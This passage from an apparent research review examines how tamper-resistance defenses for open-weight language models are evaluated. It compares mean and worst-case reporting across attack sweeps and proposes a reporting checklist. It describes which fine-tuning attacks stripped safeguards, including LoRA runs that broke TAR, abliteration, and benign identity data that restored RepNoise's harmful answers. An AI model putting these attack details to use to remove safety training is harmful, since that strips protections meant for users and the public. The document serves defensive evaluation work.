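| CTRL | 5 epochs instead of 50 | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | No change listed | No benefit found, even with the original code |
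| SDD | Learning rate 40 times higher | Roughly matched the published pattern |
| T-Vaccine | Mostly the original code | 7% harmful answers, compared with 15% in the original paper |
| TAR | Uses the original code | Average harmfulness of 0.717, compared with 0.760 undefended |

Several of these checks are weak evidence that the defense works as its developers intended. The attack used to check Booster raised even the undefended model's score to only 0.18, far below the scores in the main sweeps. CRL's check involved no fine-tuning. TAR's improvement of 0.043 is small, and much less than the advantage of the weights its developers released. The result for the re-implemented TAR may therefore reflect the difficulty of reproducing TAR more than how well it can work.

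The changes to CTRL and SDD were reasonable, because fifty epochs of CTRL made the model forget much of what it knew, and SDD had little effect at its published learning rate. The changes also show that a defense's published settings don't always suit a new model.

### Tuning the defense as well as the attack

A sweep that tunes the attack but leaves the defense at its default settings can be unfair to the defense. The attacker gets 40 attempts to find what works on a particular model, while the defense may be using settings chosen for a different model. A real developer would tune the defense before release, but the attacker could still search again after seeing the final model.

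A complete test would therefore look for the defense settings d that minimize

max H(a, d), over all attacks a with U(a, d) ≥ 0.9 × U(d)

where H is harmfulness after the attack, U(a, d) is general ability after the attack and U(d) is general ability before it. With 30 versions of the defense and 40 attack trials on each, this takes 1,200 attack runs for one type of attack on one model.

Hossain and colleagues ran a test that needed less compute on Booster and on TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR. They first found the best configuration of a weakened attack against the undefended model. They then used Optuna to search 30 configurations of each defense for the one that left the model least harmful after that attack. On Qwen3-8B, Booster's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 (apparently the scores for its default and tuned settings). Against the full attack, every score stayed at 0.82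 or above.

Bad default settings can therefore make a defense look much weaker against a modest attacker than it is. Someone who tested only Booster's defaults would have concluded that it offered little protection, while someone who tested only the weakened attack after tuning would have called it a success. The 0.07 also makes the defense look better than it is, because it comes from the same attack that guided the tuning. Evaluators of tuned defenses need attacks that played no part in the tuning, just as machine learning researchers normally keep separate test data.

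The results against the full attack don't rule out that some configuration of Booster would work. The search optimized Booster against a single weakened attack, so it did not select for resistance to stronger ones. It also covered only a small part of the search space, which has 12 hyperparameters. The eight with a fixed list of values already make 5,184 combinations. TAR-V is an even less complete test of TAR, because it simulates one step of SGD instead of 64 steps of AdamW.

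Tuning can also change how defenses compare. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five defenses 100 trials each on Qwen2.5-7B. They studied abliteration, an attack that removes refusals by editing the weights without fine-tuning. Their overall score combines low harmfulness with the quality of the model's answers and its general ability, so higher is better. The table compares each defense's default score with the best of its three leading trials.

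| Defense | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ART | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| RR | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AMRA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| ReFAT | 0.29 | 0.40 |

At default settings, ART was clearly ahead of RR and AMRA. After tuning, the three were almost level, and the remaining differences mean little because each tuned model had only one seed. INSEP, the researchers' own defense, stayed first and ReFAT stayed last. Comparing the defenses only at default settings would therefore have identified the best and worst correctly but overstated ART's lead over RR and AMRA.

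The same experiment shows that guided search can spend few trials in a good region. INSEP's best configuration concentrated on the three layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart. Only six of the 115 completed trials used that setting, and Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the search under-explored it. The other two leading INSEP trials did worse than the default settings on the overall score, partly because the search had used a reduced score that omitted three of the five attacks.

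### What the search leaves fixed

Every sweep leaves some settings fixed, and a defense may depend on one of them. *TamperBench* always uses AdamW, a choice it supports with a separate test on an undefended model. It also fixes the batch size, the number of harmful examples and their source.

The data may matter as much as the settings. An earlier version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, used fewer harmful examples, with 64 in its LoRA attack and about 100 among 5,000 in its jailbreak-tuning attacks. In that version, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet, which the KDD version lists as CRL, often the most robust defense that preserved ability. It lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks by 0.25. In the KDD version, with 1,350 harmful examples in each malicious fine-tuning attack, the reduction was only 0.06, and the paper concluded that current defenses largely fail. Longer training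 and differences in scoring may also have contributed to the change.

The source of the examples can matter even when their number stays the same. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* attacked PATCHER with three datasets and then tested it on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the model answered.

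| Source of the attack data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56 | 18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70 | 37 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76 | 71 |

PATCHER's advantage was 38 points when the attack used BeaverTails but only 5 when it used Toxic-DPO. On two other sets of test requests, it still led by about 10 and 14 points after the Toxic-DPO attack, so the defense hadn't failed completely. *TamperBench* takes its harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, so a sweep over learning rates and step counts with that data alone could miss the much weaker protection against Toxic-DPO.

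Evaluators can add the dataset to a random search as one more setting without increasing the number of runs, but each dataset then gets fewer runs. Suppose strong attacks make up 5 percent of the configurations with one dataset and none of those with two others. Searching all three together lowers the share to 1.7 percent, and the chance that 40 runs find a strong attack drops from 87 to 49 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 179 runs instead of 59.

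## Mean or worst case: what an evaluation should report

Researchers usually summarize the many scores from a sweep in one headline figure, and the choice of figure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 26 attacks leave a defended model at 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing, and two others raise its score to 60 percent. The defense seems to work if judged by the mean, which is (26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5 percent, but seems to fail if judged by the maximum of 60 percent. A second defense that ended at 35 percent after every attack would have a worse mean, but would hold a determined attacker to a much lower score.

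### The argument for the worst case

Qi and colleagues separate two problems that a developer might want to solve. One is average-case safety, or how likely an ordinary user is to remove the safeguards by accident. The other is worst-case security, or whether any attacker can remove them on purpose. A mean suits the first problem if the tested configurations resemble what ordinary users do. For the second, the case for reporting the worst result rests on three premises:

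1. The attacker chooses the configuration after the developer has released the model.
2. Failed runs cost the attacker little.
3. One successful run produces a model that other people can copy.

If all three hold, the developer can't claim more resistance than the model showed against the strongest configuration anyone has found.

The first premise is true of any downloadable model, but the attacker also has to recognize a successful run. That is easy when the goal is to remove refusals, because the attacker can make a harmful request and see whether the model complies. Hazardous knowledge is harder to judge, since someone without expertise can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. A public test like WMDP-Bio helps, but it is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

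How well the second premise holds depends on the model's size. A 1,000-step attack on a model with 8 billion weights costs only a few dollars, and the developer can't see failed attempts or block further ones. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has roughly 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up 6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 43 Nvidia H200 processors before training starts. An attacker who can afford only a few runs on such a model will care a lot about how often an attack works.

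The third premise is the strongest. According to the framework, a single modified copy can reach a large number of users, so most of them never have to run an attack. If a search costs $5,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $5 each. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers can't "unrelease" a model, so they can't repair a defense once someone has broken it. The copy is useful only if the model still works, so evaluations need a utility limit. Websites that host models can delete harmful copies, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that these sites can struggle to identify such copies reliably.

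The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found, so a high maximum can refute a claim of resistance. How strongly a low maximum supports such a claim depends on how thorough the search was.

### TAR's 28 attacks

The headline result for TAR's biology model in 2024 was a mean of 31.3 percent over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues object that many of these attacks were similar. Twenty fine-tuned the model on the same biology texts with different settings, and the other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which both teams found could break the defense, so LoRA attacks had a weight of just 7 percent in the mean. Qi and colleagues argue that an average should account for clusters of similar attacks, and that a security evaluation should emphasize the two LoRA failures.

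In the conference version of the TAR paper, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at about 30 percent or below, and the other eight raised it to between 43 and 68 percent. The mean was 35.2 percent, which falls between the two groups. The table compares TAR with four other defenses under the same attacks. Max Entropy trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, and Min Posterior lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

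| Defense | Mean over 26 attacks | Strongest attack | Attacks reaching 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 35.2% | 68% | 4 |
| LLMU | 61.3% | 72% | 19 |
| RMU | 64.9% | 71% | 22 |
| Max Entropy | 65.8% | 72% | 22 |
| Min Posterior | 66.0% | 72% | 22 |

TAR leads the next-best defense by 26 points on the mean but by only three on the strongest attack. Before any attack, TAR had lowered the model's score from 70.5 to 28.1 percent. On average, attacks recovered 17 percent of that loss, but the strongest recovered 94 percent, raising the score to 68 percent. That score is itself an average over three seeds, so the best single run may have scored higher.

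The mean also depends on which attacks the evaluators happened to include, so it can change even when the model is equally easy to break. The 24 attacks with full fine-tuning averaged roughly 32 percent, and the two with LoRA averaged 65 percent. Giving the two methods equal weight would raise the overall mean to about 49 percent. Adding another 26 attacks as weak as the one with SGD, which scored 24 percent, would instead lower it to below 30 percent.

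Tamirisa and colleagues write in their abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". This claim covers every attacker, but four of their own 500-step attacks reached 60 percent. A careful reader can find the problem because the paper reports all the scores and acknowledges the weakness to LoRA, but the abstract and main results table alone don't reveal it.

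Reporting the worst case doesn't always make a defense look bad. TAR's chemistry and cybersecurity versions, which each faced 24 attacks, held up better than the biology version. The last column shows the lowest maximum among the other four defenses.

| Version of TAR | Undefended | Before attack | Mean after attack | Strongest attack | Best other defense, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
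| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% | 71% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% | 51% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% | 45% |

In chemistry and cybersecurity, the strongest attack recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and TAR kept a clear lead over the other defenses. The means for the three versions are within about eight points of each other, so they don't show how much worse the biology version did. LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, in all three fields, but it had little weight in each mean. The chemistry and cybersecurity results still need outside testing.

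### Objections to reporting the worst case

One objection to reporting the worst case is that the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the harm. Suppose 40 configurations all produce models that comply with exactly half of harmful requests, and an evaluator tests each model on its own random set of 100 requests. Each score then has a standard error of five points, and the highest of the 40 will average about 61 percent. With 1,273 requests per model, the number of questions in WMDP-Bio, the highest score would average about 53 percent.

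Evaluators can check how much the winning attack's score depended on luck. Scoring the same saved weights on new prompts removes the luck that came from the original prompts, and repeating the training with new seeds shows how often the configuration works. A configuration that fails in most repeats can still be dangerous, because the attacker keeps the weights from the lucky run. The report should give the winner's score on new prompts and the number of repeat runs that came close to it.

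A second objection is that no search can cover every attack, so nobody ever knows the worst case. Qi and colleagues respond that developers should limit their claims to what they have tested, as the makers of a safe do with a 15-minute rating. TAR's published scores would support the claim that its biology model averaged no more than about 30 percent in 14 attacks of 500 steps, using full fine-tuning and AdamW at a constant 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁵ after at most 30 warm-up steps. This is a real improvement over the other defenses.

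However, the comparison with a safe is imperfect, because a burglar has limited time and can carry only so many tools, while nothing similar stops an attacker from switching to LoRA or adding warm-up steps. Some attackers do have limited computing power or training data, so limits on these can be realistic, but a limit on the optimizer or adapter describes only the tests. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to name the tools an attacker may use and then search extensively across all of them.

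*Gradient Immunity* is unusually explicit about which attacks its defense covers. The defense leaves most of the weights trainable and protects a small set that matters for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting them. The paper excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that they require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Readers need evidence for that claim, because if freezing is the only protection, an attacker with all the weights can unfreeze the protected ones.

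Some defenders of averages would reply that a defense doesn't have to stop everyone. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR and value it for raising their initial costs. Qi and colleagues agree that such a defense could be useful, even if it doesn't improve security in the worst case. The individual scores show this benefit better than the mean does. The table shows the chance that an attacker who tries the 26 biology attacks in random order has reached 60 percent after a given number of tries.

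| Attacks tried | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 3 | 41% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 88% | 100% |

On average, the attacker needs 5.4 tries against TAR and 1.2 against RMU. TAR makes the attack harder, but each run costs only a few dollars, so the extra tries probably add less than $25. An attacker who has read the paper would start with LoRA and need only one try. TAR's benefit would be much larger for a model that costs thousands of dollars to fine-tune.

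Hossain and colleagues report both the worst case and an average over malicious attacks, and they take the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need. Their average is harder to dilute than TAR's because each type of attack contributes only its strongest result from a sweep. Evaluators can learn different things from the two figures. Qwen3-4B had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its base version, but the averages were further apart, at 0.76 and 0.84. The additional training seems to have weakened some attacks with little effect on the strongest one.

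Still, an average harmfulness score doesn't measure how many attempts an attack takes or how much it costs. Evaluators can show what an attack requires more directly by reporting the worst result at several attack budgets. After being tuned on Qwen3-8B, Booster withstood the weakened attack in *TamperBench*, which had at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, but not the full attack. Publishing only one of these results would overstate or understate the protection Booster provides.

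The last objection is that large sweeps take too much compute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and adds that researchers don't yet know which configurations are essential and which are redundant. A small laboratory can't run thousands of attacks on every defense it develops.

A developer can learn a lot from a few well-chosen attacks, because someone who knows why an attack failed can often guess what would make it succeed. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by working out why earlier attacks had failed, not by running a bigger sweep. Their diagnosis exposed a weakness that 28 attacks had missed.

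A small test could then proceed in stages. The first 12 runs would cover full fine-tuning and LoRA, each with three learning rates and two schedules. Repeating the two strongest configurations with five new seeds each adds ten runs, and three runs at twice the length bring the total to 25. If a 1,000-step run on an 8-billion-weight model costs about $5, as O'Brien and colleagues' attacks suggest, the test would cost around $140. Running the first 12 attacks on the undefended baseline as well would add $60. These figures leave out staff time and the cost of scoring the models.

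Such a test would support only a modest claim, but others can build on it if the laboratory releases the defended weights and the attack code. They don't have to write their own attacks, because *TamperBench* can run a chosen set of attacks on a model from a single script and also supports warm-up.

### A checklist and a minimal report

Qi and colleagues turned the problems they found into a checklist for evaluators:

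1. Repeat each attack with different seeds and report the worst result.
2. Use attack code that many people have already used and tested.
3. Either limit the claim to attacks that the defense reliably stops, or test widely across everything the claim covers. For a claim about all fine-tuning, this includes the learning rate, number of steps, dataset, warm-up and choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA.
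4. Run a broad set of common safety and ability tests to look for side effects.
5. Be cautious about claiming that a model has "unlearned" something. Check whether the knowledge returns with a different prompt format or after training on unrelated data.

The fourth item comes from side effects that TAR's original evaluation missed. The second version of the biology model became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that the original model would have refused. A developer who measured only hazardous biology knowledge would have missed both problems.

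The evidence for the fifth item includes a result with RepNoise, which is supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. This happened both with examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity and with ordinary questions and answers. Neither set contained harmful answers from which the model could have relearned the information, so much of it must still have been there. A test that used only harmful training data couldn't have shown whether the model had relearned the information or still had it.

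The checklist doesn't specify how many seeds or configurations are enough, or how to present the results. Other researchers' proposals fill some of these gaps, and the table combines those proposals into a minimal report.

| Part of the report | Contents | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The attacks and budgets covered by the claim, and the reason for each exclusion | Qi and colleagues |
| Search | The range of each setting, the number of runs, and how the evaluators chose them | Hossain and colleagues |
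| Worst case | The most harmful result within the utility limit, its configuration, and the equivalent result for the undefended baseline | Hossain and colleagues |
| Reliability | The results of repeating the strongest attack with new seeds | Qi and colleagues |
| Budget | The worst result at several training lengths, including one twice as long as the main test | Dahlgren and Muhamed; Carlini and colleagues |
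| All results | A score for every attack | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Side effects | General ability and other safety scores before and after adding the defense | Qi and colleagues |

The reliability row should also include the winning attack's score on prompts not used in the search. A mean can still appear next to the full list of scores, where readers can see which attacks it averages.

A short report on TAR's biology model could read as follows: The strongest of 26 attacks, a 500-step run with LoRA, raised the WMDP-Bio score from 28 to 68 percent on average over three seeds; the undefended model scored 70.5 percent. Four attacks reached 60 percent, and 18 stayed at about 30 percent or below. The defense lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. The tests included no run longer than 500 steps and no warm-up longer than 30 steps.

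### What developers of open-weight models report

Most developers of leading open-weight models have published no such results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI's documentation, for gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The documentation for six of the ten at least briefly described filtering or selecting training data for safety, but none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The review also covered several image and video generators, and none of their developers reported tampering tests.

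The reviewers caution that a developer may have run tests without publishing them. They also suggest that good methods may not exist yet, and note that private companies have little incentive to develop them. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't use the developers' reports to compare these models' resistance.

OpenAI's tests addressed a somewhat different question from the TAR and RepNoise papers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarizes the results on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks. Comparing a model with others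 that people can already download helps a developer judge how much danger a release would add, but it doesn't show how well the model's safeguards resist an attack.

The review covers models released up to October 2025, and expectations have risen since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires examining what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate this rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, calls adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before an open release. One of the two organizations that wrote it is Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine model families with no reported tampering tests.

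Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. It said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether it met that aim depends partly on what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it on hacking material. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests on biology knowledge, filtering worked well against attacks, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists hacking as an unsolved case because the harmful skills overlap closely with useful ones. An attacker would start with a model that already codes well, so a low hacking score before fine-tuning may be a poor predictor of the score afterward.
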